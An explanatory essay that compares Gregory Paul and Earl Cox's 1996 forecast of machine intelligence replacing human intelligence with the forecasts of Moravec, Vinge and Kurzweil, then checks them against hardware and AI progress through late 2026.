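# Gregory Paul's forecasts of superhuman machine minds in "Beyond Humanity" (1996) and how they have held up

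## The 1996 book and what it predicted

*Beyond Humanity: CyberEvolution and Future Minds* is a work of popular science and forecasting by Gregory S. Paul and Earl D. Cox, which Charles River Media published in the autumn of 1996. Its main claim is that machine intelligence will replace human intelligence, probably within the lifetimes of many people alive in 1996.

Paul is a palaeontologist and illustrator. He wrote *Predatory Dinosaurs of the World* (1988) and, according to Goodreads, has a screen credit as dinosaur specialist on *Jurassic Park*. Cox specialised in fuzzy logic, a way of programming computers to reason with degrees of truth instead of just yes or no. He founded the Metus Systems Group and advised clients such as American Express and Motorola.

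Paul is a dinosaur expert, and "Beyond Humanity" treats thinking machines as part of the history of life. According to a description of the book on the Secular Policy Institute's site, Darwin saw that evolutionary change drives the living world but did not appreciate how deeply, or how soon, science and technology would change human minds.

### The ideas behind the forecast

Forecasts of this kind usually start from computing speed, which engineers measure in operations per second. An operation is one small step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has investigated the brain's computing power, counts "floating point" operations, which are arithmetic on numbers stored in something like scientific notation. Earlier writers often count in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

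A computer reaches brain-equivalent computing when it does as many operations per second as a human brain. Nobody can measure the brain's number directly, so forecasters have to estimate it. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina. Based on his work on robot vision, he estimated that doing the retina's job at the same speed would take a billion computations per second, about what an average supercomputer could do at the time. He scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion operations per second.

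That left a ten-thousandfold gap between the supercomputer and the brain. Forecasters expected it to close through Moore's law, the observation Gordon Moore first made in 1965 that the number of components on a chip doubles about every two years. Ten doublings take twenty years and multiply the number by 1,024, which matches Moravec's summary of the century's progress in machine calculation as a thousandfold every twenty years. Closing a ten-thousandfold gap would take a little over thirteen doublings, or about 27 years, from 1993 to roughly 2020.

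If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were a thousand times too low, computers would need only ten more doublings to match the brain, and the date would slip to about 2040. A forecaster could therefore be badly wrong about the brain and still be roughly right about the decade, provided the doubling continued.

The weaker point was whether the trend would continue. In the late 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was otherwise sympathetic to such forecasts, wrote in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that Moore's law probably had little predictive power beyond the next fifteen years. *Information Technology and Artificial Intelligence* (Lombardo, 2023), a survey from the early 2000s, reports that the physicist Michio Kaku expected silicon chips to reach the limits of miniaturisation around 2020, after which computers would need another medium, such as light or DNA.

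A computer needs more than speed to be intelligent. Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can do, and superhuman AI means one that clearly exceeds the best humans across that range. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was superhuman at chess but useless at everything else. Lombardo quotes Moravec's later estimate that it had about 3% of the brain's computing power. Even a computer with as much computing power as the brain would be only a very fast calculator without a suitable program. Early AI researchers had already met this problem when their programs of the 1950s and 1960s could produce mathematical proofs, but perception and common sense turned out to be much harder.

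Most forecasters nonetheless expect superhuman AI soon after human-level AI. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge reasoned that if people can build a machine that equals a human, there is little doubt that they can build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards.

Uploading, a different route to a machine mind, means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer so that it continues there. This is attractive because brains age, and a machine could in principle maintain itself indefinitely. Paul uses the word "cybermind" for any conscious mind that runs on a machine, whether engineers built it from scratch or copied it from a person.

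### The forecast

The publisher announced the book in a press release on 12 November 1996, and Enigl (1996) forwarded the release to an email list that day under the heading *Reverse Engineering of God*. The release quotes two passages from the first chapter but gives no estimate of the brain's computing power and no calendar year for any milestone. The forecast described below comes from this release, and the book itself may be more exact.

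In that version, "the replacement of human intelligence by cyber-intelligence" will probably come "within the lifespan of many who are alive today". The release calls this the greatest revolution in Earth's history. It also says the book describes "the ultimate Internet", in which human consciousnesses mingle directly inside computer systems, and takes an often irreverent look at the future of religion.

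Paul and Cox give two kinds of reason in the quoted passages. The first is speed. They argue that computing power, neuroscience and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) are advancing so fast that together they will produce "the most significant evolutionary developments since the origin of life itself". They do not explain in the passage how the three fit together, but probably faster computers provide the capacity, neuroscience shows what a brain does with its own capacity, and nanotechnology offers a way to build or examine structures as small and dense as brain tissue.

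The other reason is that Paul and Cox consider thinking and consciousness "exclusively natural and physical". They argue that people can ultimately understand anything physical, and can replicate what they understand. They name personal immortality as the purpose of doing so.

Each step in that argument is open to challenge. The physicist Roger Penrose and the futurist Michael Zey both argued that consciousness involves processes no computation can reproduce. If so, no computer will ever be conscious, however fast it runs. Lombardo reasonably asks why, if someone could describe the physical system that makes the brain non-computational, engineers couldn't build another system of that type. This reply supports the principle that people can replicate a mind, but it does much less to support the schedule. If Penrose were right, decades of faster computers would have been progress on the wrong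 kind of machine, and we could not use Moore's law to predict when the right one might arrive.

Even if Penrose is wrong, we can't predict when a mind will be copied just from the fact that it is physical. Many wholly physical things are still beyond anyone's ability to copy. Paul and Cox write that the mind's processes are "ultimately" knowable, which could mean 2030 or 2300. The timing therefore has to rest on the pace of technology, the part of the case where the release gives readers the least to check.

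### Turning a lifespan into a deadline

Paul and Cox predicted that cyber-intelligence would replace human intelligence "within the lifespan of many who are alive today." Assuming a lifespan of 80 years, someone aged 20 in 1996 would die in 2056, and a baby born that year would die in 2076. On a strict reading, the replacement has to happen by 2056, so that people who were already adults when the book came out can witness it. A generous reading extends the deadline to 2076.

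Eighty years is a reasonable round figure for a lifespan. Lombardo (2023), in *Life, Biotechnology, and Purposeful Biological Evolution*, another chapter from the early 2000s, puts life expectancy in the United States at about 77 and the longest human life at around 120. Using 77 would move both deadlines three years earlier. Using 120 would give the 1996 baby until 2116, but too few people live that long to count as "many".

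Paul and Cox's deadline, "the lifespan of many who are alive today", would move later if medicine added decades to people's lives. Many people who expected thinking machines in this period also expected much longer lives. The forecaster Ian Pearson, whom Lombardo quotes, predicted an average life expectancy of 100 to 130 years by 2020, and no country came close. It makes sense to judge the forecast by lifespans as they stood in 1996, since a deadline that moves with medical progress would weaken it.

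The wording is also generous in setting no earliest date. Replacement in 2005 would have fitted the forecast as well as replacement in 2055, but the forecast cannot fail until 2056 at the soonest. The wording also includes "probably". Someone who gives an event a 60% chance allows a 40% chance that it won't happen, so a miss would count against Paul and Cox without strictly refuting them.

"Replacement" is the most ambiguous term. Suppose superhuman AI arrives in 2040 and people still run governments and companies, but machines do most of the thinking for them. The release does not make clear whether cyber-intelligence would then have replaced human intelligence. A workable test is whether machines do most of the intellectual work that people did in 1996, and do it better. Passing that test requires human-level AI, but a machine that only matched a person, at enormous cost, would not be enough.

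Paul and Cox expected conscious machines, but there is no agreed way to check whether a machine is conscious, so consciousness has to be left out when judging their forecasts. A machine that talks exactly like a thinking person might still have no inner experience, as critics of Alan Turing's conversation test have argued for decades.

The strict version of the forecast will have failed if people in 2056 still do large parts of the world's intellectual work better than any machine, and the generous version will have failed if that is still true in 2076. If superhuman AI arrives on time but owes nothing to brain science or nanotechnology, the forecast will have been right about the date but wrong about the explanation. Uploading should be judged separately, because machines could overtake people without anyone ever copying a brain.

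A deadline of 2056 was less bold than it sounds. In the *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a collection of public forecasts maintained by the research group AI Impacts, the median year by which forecasters thought human-level AI more likely than not is 2037. Forecasters writing before 2000 allowed about as many years as those writing later, so a typical forecast from 1996 would have named an even earlier year. Replacement requires more than human-level AI, which justifies some extra time, but Paul and Cox allowed at least nineteen years more than the median. However, 2056 is only the limit they gave in public, and they may privately have expected replacement much sooner.

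The science writer Michael Shermer has criticised futurists who place the biggest event in history within their own lifetimes. Shermer (2012) becomes suspicious "whenever a soothsayer writes himself and his generation into the forecast". The Maes–Garreau law describes a similar habit, holding that people tend to predict exciting technologies for the end of their own lives. AI Impacts concluded that the law probably does not hold for predictions of human-level AI, so it is a weak reason to discount the release's promise to "many who are alive today". The law also fits Paul and Cox rather loosely, because that promise includes people born in 1996, and two authors in mid-career could believe it without expecting to be alive themselves.

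Paul's later statements were no more precise about timing, and his 1996 forecast is still the easiest of the three to test. In *HELL IF I KNOW*, Paul (2010) counted himself among those who had predicted uploading "in the not too distant future". In *What Will AI's Think About Old-Fashioned Human Minds?*, Paul (2015) wrote that the technologies for non-biological conscious minds were "not on hand" and that thinking machines would "eventually" become fairly easy to make. He compared them with aircraft, which nobody could build in 1901 but a hobbyist can now assemble in a garage. The comparison shows that a technology can go from impossible to ordinary within a long human life, but not that machine minds will do so. Paul allowed that they might never work.

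### Reception

The book seems to have found a small audience, mostly among people who already liked the subject. Tom Easton, a regular book reviewer for the science-fiction magazine *Analog*, covered it in the May 1997 issue (Easton, 1997). His review of a similar book, Moravec's *Robot*, gives some idea of how such ideas were received at the time. Easton (1999) wrote that they were not terribly strange to anyone brought up on science fiction. He thought AI was still too primitive for anybody to predict great leaps with confidence, but that it was equally unreasonable to insist that the leaps could not happen. He sided with Moravec, although he thought both camps held their positions with almost religious conviction.

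CBHD, a bioethics centre, lists the book with the publisher's description. General readers showed little interest. By March 2026 the book's Goodreads page had thirteen ratings, averaging about 3.8 out of 5, and no written reviews. Even among enthusiasts it was a secondary title. Nanotechnology Now's *Extropian & Transhumanist Books*, a reading list for people who hope technology will carry humanity past its biological limits, includes Paul and Cox's book in its long catalogue but not in its short selection for beginners. That selection includes Moravec's *Mind Children* and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*.

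## How Vinge, Moravec and Kurzweil dated the same event

Moravec and Kurzweil both estimated the brain's computing power and gave calendar years for their forecasts. The publisher's release for "Beyond Humanity" includes neither. Vinge gave years but no estimate of his own for the brain. All three extrapolated the same trend in computing, but their dates for machines that match or beat people range from 2005 to 2050.

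### Moravec's first dates

Moravec worked on robot vision at Stanford in the 1970s and kept finding his computers too slow. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that they were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match people at tasks like seeing. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and reach human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade".

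In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) compared the brain's computing power with that of the PDP-10, the standard AI research computer of the decade. He assumed that the brain has 40 billion neurons and that each can change state a thousand times a second, which makes 40 trillion changes a second. The PDP-10 managed about ten million on the same scale, a ratio of four million, which Moravec rounded to a million. Since a PDP-10 carried out a million instructions a second, a million of them would do about 10¹² (a trillion) operations per second.

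Computing had become ten times cheaper every five years since the 1950s. Moravec therefore expected expensive computers to match the brain's computing power within a decade, and cheap ones to match it by the end of the century.

Moravec dated the intelligent machine itself by analogy with evolution. Roughly 300 million years separated the first neuron from the worm, with similar gaps between worms and simple vertebrates and between simple vertebrates and us. Electronics had gone from switching (1920) to computers (1950) to semi-intelligent programs (1980) in steps of thirty years, so he expected truly smart machines by 2010. The argument is weak because anyone who picks the milestones can make them evenly spaced, and the pace of evolution is very little evidence of how long programming takes. Moravec conceded that the timing of the right programs was "a matter of controversy".

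In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained the early optimism. His ten-year date had assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, with a few billion dollars spent on wiring together a million cheap processors. By the end of the 1970s he could see that nobody would pay for that. He then hoped for an effort like that of the weapons laboratories, which would have taken about twenty years, but by the mid-1980s he had given up on that too. From then on he extrapolated the price of ordinary computers. His dates slipped partly because he was no longer forecasting the result of a crash project, but a machine that anyone could buy.

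### From the retina to the brain

Moravec's *After Life* (1989), an article adapted from *Mind Children*, explains how he arrived at his figure of ten trillion operations per second. He based the estimate on the retina because neuroscientists understood it well and programmers had already written software for similar work.

The retina sends its results to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. About ten times a second, each fibre carries a result for one small patch of the image, such as whether it contains an edge or something moving. That makes ten million results a second. An efficient vision program needed at least 100 instructions to produce each one, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second.

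The next step is to scale up to the whole brain, and here Moravec had two possible multipliers. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, but 100,000 times the volume, because retinal neurons are unusually small. The first multiplier gives 10¹² operations per second and the second gives 10¹⁴. Moravec chose "a compromise factor of 10,000" and got 10¹³. The compromise is reasonable enough, but no measurement supports it. (In 2004 he remembered having scaled by neuron count, which would have given him a tenth of that figure.)

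If computing power grew a thousandfold every twenty years, his usual rate, a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years, around 2010, and a personal computer would do so in forty, around 2029.

### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge borrowed Moravec's hardware forecast and drew a more dramatic conclusion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA symposium in March 1993, he predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He called the event the Singularity because he thought humans could not foresee what would happen after it.

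The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for the past thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results in thirty years. Vinge responded by giving calendar dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

He described four routes:

- engineers build a superhumanly intelligent computer;
- a large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman mind;
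- people become so closely linked to computers that the combination counts as superhuman;
- biologists improve the human brain itself.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. He thought linking people to computers would probably be easier than building a mind from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. But he also wrote that the first three routes depend on better hardware. If hardware stalled, those three would probably fail together, so having four routes is less reassuring than it would be if they were independent.

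Vinge reported on a workshop held in August 1992 by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants accepted Moravec's view that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. A more optimistic minority thought the largest computers of 1992 were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computers might be ten billion times too weak.

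A ten-billionfold gap is about 33 doublings, or 66 years at one doubling every two years, which leads to 2058. In that case, Vinge thought the Singularity might never happen instead of just arriving later. He thought engineers would need smarter machines to design ever more complicated hardware, and that without them progress would level off in the early 2000s.

His dates are a little hard to reconcile. He expected many false starts in developing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only once hardware was substantially more powerful than the brain. If hardware matched the brain only towards the end of the workshop's range, a machine mind by 2030 was out of reach. His 2030 limit holds only if the hardware arrives fairly early or a human-computer combination reaches superhuman intelligence first.

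### Moravec raises his estimate

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec dropped the compromise and scaled by volume alone. He multiplied 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 to get 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ operations per second. In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), he scaled by weight and got nearly the same answer. The retina's processing circuitry weighs about 0.02 grams and the brain 1,500 grams, a ratio of 75,000, which gives 75 million MIPS before rounding up.

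Moravec used Deep Blue to check his new estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue played chess about as well as Kasparov, using the equivalent of about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But the only reason to choose a thirtieth is that it makes the two numbers agree, so the check adds very little support for the estimate.

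In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Robin Hanson, Anders Sandberg and others questioned both the estimate and how Moravec used it. Sandberg doubted that the retina was typical, because it is a thin, highly specialised sheet, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. He estimated the number of signals instead, assuming that the cortex has about 100 million small groups of neurons, each linked to 1% of the others. That gives 10¹⁴ links. At 100 signals a second per link, the total is 10¹⁶ operations per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

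Moravec replied that the final computation matters, however much switching the brain does to produce it. He also defended volume as the right multiplier. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron of twice the size, so he expected evolution to maximise the computing done in each cubic centimetre, regardless of the number of neurons.

Moravec's 1998 forecast also rests on an economic judgement. He thought the biggest supercomputers were within a factor of a hundred of the brain's power and that their successors a decade later would be more than powerful enough. But he didn't expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one human when there were already plenty of humans. He therefore based his date on when a "brain" would cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

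In *Rise of the Robots* he gave a later date, predicting a freely moving machine with the intellectual abilities of a person by 2040. Machines with the mind of a lizard would arrive by 2010, followed by a mouse-like and then a monkey-like generation. In the article's subtitle, robots start to rival human intelligence by 2050, while in its last paragraph they surpass it "well before 2050", so 2040 seems to be his central date and 2050 the outer limit.

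### Kurzweil's count

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had built reading machines and speech recognition systems, counted connections between neurons. Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, multiplied three numbers:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections per neuron × 200 calculations per second per connection = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil's estimate is 200 times Moravec's 1998 figure, mostly because the two men were measuring different things. Kurzweil counted everything the brain's connections do, whether or not a computer would need to copy it. Moravec estimated how many instructions an efficient program would need to produce the same result. If the brain is wasteful, Moravec's method is the better guide to what an intelligent machine requires. But someone who wants to copy a particular brain without knowing which details matter has more reason to use Kurzweil's.

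Although Kurzweil set a larger target, he expected cheap hardware at least as soon as Moravec did. In the text of the 2001 essay, personal computers match the brain around 2020, and in his formula a $1,000 machine does so around 2023. He reached these dates by assuming faster growth. By his estimate, computing per dollar had doubled every three years up to 1950, then every two years, and by 2001 was doubling every year and still speeding up. From 2000 onwards he also counted a simpler kind of calculation, used in artificial neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary computing. He estimated that this assumption alone made the date about six years earlier.

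The exact year is less reliable than the formula suggests. The appendix to Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *SingularityisNear Appendix* (2005), halves the estimate of the brain's computing power to 10¹⁶ but keeps the date at 2023. The lower target should have made the date about a year earlier.

Kurzweil dated the hardware and the software separately in Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008). He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain's processing power by around 2020 and that engineers would have largely mastered the software of intelligence by 2029.

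Kurzweil has kept to 2029 since, though he has described the milestone in different ways. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as telling a podcast, "I still predict 2029", and itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, a Hungarian news report from September 2026, says he stands by the date. On the American radio programme Science Friday, he described the milestone as a machine passing the Turing test, which means conversing so well that a judge can't tell it from a person, and added that it would probably happen sooner.

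In the same interview, Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the Singularity. That is fifteen years after Vinge's 2030, but the two men define the word differently. Vinge's Singularity begins when superhuman intelligence arrives, while Kurzweil's is a later stage, when change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. Kurzweil expects machines to far surpass people as soon as they reach human level, which he dates to 2029, so that is the date to compare with Vinge's.

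### How much the brain estimate matters

Kurzweil's target of 2 × 10¹⁶ is 2,000 times Moravec's 10¹³. Reaching it takes about 11 more doublings, or 22 years at one doubling every two years and 11 years at one a year. Kurzweil wrote that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years, and he was right given his assumptions about growth.

Those assumptions affect the date more than the estimate of the brain's computing power does. In 1999 Moravec estimated that a typical personal computer was a million times too weak to match his figure of 10¹⁴ for the brain, a gap of 20 doublings. Computers would close that gap in 2019 at one doubling a year, or in 2039 at one every two years. With Kurzweil's figure for the brain, the gap is nearly 28 doublings, and the dates become 2027 and 2054. Switching between the brain figures moves the date by 8 to 15 years,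 while switching between the growth rates moves it by 20 to 27.

Moravec wavered between the two rates. In 1999 he wrote that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, but he allowed 30 or 40 years to close the millionfold gap "at the present pace". Doubling every year would close it in 20 years.

Changes in Moravec's estimates of the computing power needed and of how fast prices would fall also tended to cancel out. In the 1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. In the late 1990s he wanted ten times the power at a tenth of the price, or a hundred times more computing per dollar, and still expected it by about 2030. He explained that new data showed prices falling faster. That may well be right, but his forecasts would look the same if he had kept the date out of habit.

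### Hardware and software

Moravec based his date for machine intelligence mainly on when the hardware would be powerful enough, because he thought weak computers had held AI back. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI researchers, who were short of money, kept using machines of about 1 MIPS. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, believed that those machines were good enough and that the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs. If Moravec was right that weak computers explained thirty years of disappointment, stronger ones should end it, and machine minds should arrive at roughly the same time as the hardware.

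He had some evidence for this. Programs that read printed text used hand-built rules when computers reached 10 MIPS, and began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples when computers passed 100 MIPS.

Hanson objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from areas that many AI researchers had avoided because the work needed so much computing. Those researchers chose problems where they thought progress was limited by how much a program knew. If they were right, there is no particular reason for progress on those problems to keep pace with hardware.

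Moravec answered that computing power was "the pacing factor for AI" under current conditions, but he partly conceded the point when he gave figures. In his model, 1,000 researchers with ordinary computers would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers with supercomputers would have it in year 14, but he doubted that so few people could get through the necessary trial and error in time. Research therefore takes time too, and the hardware date is only the earliest date at which human-level AI becomes likely. His later dates fit this model better than they fit his claim about computing power, since he put cheap hardware in the 2020s and the human-level robot in 2040.

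Moravec also said he would be proved wrong if robots still lacked some human or animal skill once their computers were powerful enough to match the whole brain.

Vinge expected the software to come later than the hardware but never said how much later, so his single window from 2005 to 2030 has to cover both.

Kurzweil distinguished most clearly between hardware and software. He called brain-level hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and in Edge's *The Singularity* he said that many observers accepted his hardware forecast but that the software was more controversial. He thought he could date the software too, because he expected engineers to copy it from the brain with scanners that were improving exponentially. This let him treat an open-ended research problem as another trend to extrapolate.

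It also makes 2029 depend on how useful the scans are. In the 2008 article he thought robots small enough to scan a brain from inside were at least a couple of decades away, which leaves about a year before his deadline. His answer was that engineers needn't see every connection because the brain contains so much duplication, but he offered no calculation for 2029 like the one for 2023.

Paul and Cox made no such separation in the release that Enigl forwarded. In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

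| Forecaster | Year | Brain estimate (operations per second) | Hardware date | Human-level date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1978 | 10¹² | late 1980s at great cost, cheaply by 2000 | 2010 |
| Moravec | 1989 | 10¹³ | supercomputer about 2010, personal computer about 2029 | — |
| Vinge | 1993 | — | 2002–2032 (the workshop majority) | 2005–2030 (superhuman) |
| Paul and Cox | 1996 | — | — | "within the lifespan of many who are alive today" (replacement) |
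| Moravec | 1998–1999 | 10¹⁴ | cheap machines in the 2020s | 2040, or 2050 at the latest |
| Kurzweil | 2001–2008 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | $1,000 machine in 2020–2023 | 2029 |

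## Computers and AI from 1996 to 2026 against the forecasts

By 2013 supercomputers had passed every estimate of the brain's computing power that Moravec and Kurzweil had used to date their forecasts. Human-level AI did not follow at once and had still not fully arrived in late 2026, although AI was by then producing original mathematics.

### When the hardware arrived

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by how fast they solve a large set of equations. The table gives the year the fastest machine on the list first exceeded each estimate.

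| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Whose estimate | First machine above it | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | Moravec, 1978 | ASCI Red (United States) | 1997 |
| 10¹³ | Moravec, 1989 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 2002 |
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, 1998 | BlueGene/L (United States) | 2005 |
| 2 × 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil, 2001 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 2013 |

The date Moravec gave in 1978 for an expensive computer was about ten years too early. He then overcorrected, and the Earth Simulator reached 10¹³ operations per second eight years before the date he gave in 1989. The majority at Vinge's 1992 workshop were right by any of the three later estimates.

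These dates mean little if the estimates are far off. In 2020 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the methods for Open Philanthropy and concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. That figure lies between Moravec's last estimate and Kurzweil's, and a supercomputer passed it in 2008. But Carlsmith also put the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed at just under 10%. El Capitan, the fastest machine on the list in late 2025, ran at less than 1/500 of that speed.

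A computer's measured speed also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. The TOP500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, while AI programs can use much less precise ones. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022 that cost roughly $30,000, does about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers but fewer than 10¹⁴ on 64-bit numbers. The chip therefore beats Moravec's 1998 target at 16 bits but misses it at 64. The 16-bit count is probably fairer, since signals in the brain are too noisy for 16-digit precision.

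On that count, Moravec's forecast for cheap hardware was very good. He expected 10¹⁴ operations per second for $1,000 in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for $1,599, does about 1.6 × 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁴ for each $1,000. Kurzweil predicted 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by 2023, which was too optimistic by a factor of about 200, mainly because he assumed that growth would keep speeding up. Hardware would reach his figure nearly eight years late if performance per dollar doubled every year, and about fifteen years late if it doubled every two years.

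### Why fast computers were not enough

The early brain-equivalent supercomputers simulated the climate and nuclear weapons, and nobody had a program that would have made them intelligent. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the computer scientist Toby Walsh illustrates this with an image adapted from Vinge, of a dog that thinks faster but is still unlikely to play chess.

Researchers eventually got knowledge into computers by having them learn it. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes until the network does well on examples. The basic technique was familiar by the 1980s but gave modest results for decades. Walsh quotes Yann LeCun, one of its pioneers, as saying that the earlier networks "were not big enough". The web later supplied huge amounts of text and pictures, and graphics chips lowered the cost of the arithmetic. In 2017 Google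 researchers introduced the transformer, a network design that trains efficiently on many chips at once and that most language models now use.

Moravec and McCarthy both turned out to be partly right in their old argument. Weak computers had held AI back, as Moravec said, but the field also needed new ideas, as McCarthy said, and these came well after the hardware Moravec was waiting for.

Learning also takes far more computing than the forecasters' comparison of speeds suggests. Companies want a finished model in months, not the decades a person takes to learn. At its tested speed, Tianhe-2, which exceeded Kurzweil's figure for the brain, would have needed more than ninety years to finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

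AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that most of the company's Claude models released that year used less than 10²⁶ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the strongest models could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.

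By the age of thirty, or about 10⁹ seconds, a brain running at Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second has done about 10²³ operations. At Kurzweil's figure, it has done 2 × 10²⁵. A training run of 10²⁶ operations is a thousand times the lower total but only five times the higher one. The comparison is rough because people start with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and models are trained on far more text than anyone could read. If Kurzweil's figure is right, training some of the best models of 2026 may have taken about as much computing as a young adult's brain has done.

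They could do so because the methods kept improving. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, defines software progress as a fall in the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates that put this improvement at roughly three to four times a year. Moore's law gives about 1.4 times a year. Over five years, tripling every year multiplies effective computing power by 243, while Moore's law multiplies it by less than six.

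Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, likewise credits algorithms with much of the recent gain, though he still considers computing power an important foundation, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The two are hard to separate, because researchers need computers to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and some methods may only help in very large models. But Moravec and Vinge based their dates on hardware, and Kurzweil expected the software to come from brain scans, so none of them extrapolated the progress in algorithms that turned out to matter so much.

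Moravec also misjudged what people would pay for when he doubted that anyone would use a supercomputer to imitate one human. In the 2020s companies connected AI chips by the hundred thousand. They could justify the cost because they train a model once and then run as many copies as customers will pay for. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold. Both rates are much faster than Moore's law, partly because buyers are getting more chips as well as better ones.

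### What AI could do by late 2026

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the non-profit METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR times skilled professionals with about five years' experience on tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time people took. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works, as agents usually finish several times faster than people.

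In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put it at up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

The growth rate of time horizons is better established than their level. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, discusses an earlier estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

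Agents do worse on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on the company's own researchers, estimates that agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the rise may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

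So agents succeed about half the time on three-hour tasks at OpenAI and on 27-hour tasks in METR's tests, a ninefold difference. The most likely reason is that METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark the answers, while a researcher's tasks depend on earlier conversations, half-finished code and knowing what the project is for. Results also varied widely by type of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of the complex programming tasks for running finished models.

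The models' judgement is weaker still. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving here too. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

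In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond what any one person can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, a breadth no mathematician has matched. Many came with formal proofs, which a computer can check line by line. OpenAI withdrew only three manuscripts the next day, over a sign error, and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI.

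AI in late 2026 was therefore superhuman at some demanding intellectual work and below a competent professional at other work, often within the same job. It was not human-level AI in the sense of matching people across the full range of intellectual work. Public models also lagged behind the companies' internal ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's disclosures, describes three unreleased Anthropic models, the latest of which scored well above the company's best public model.

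### Brain science, uploading and robots

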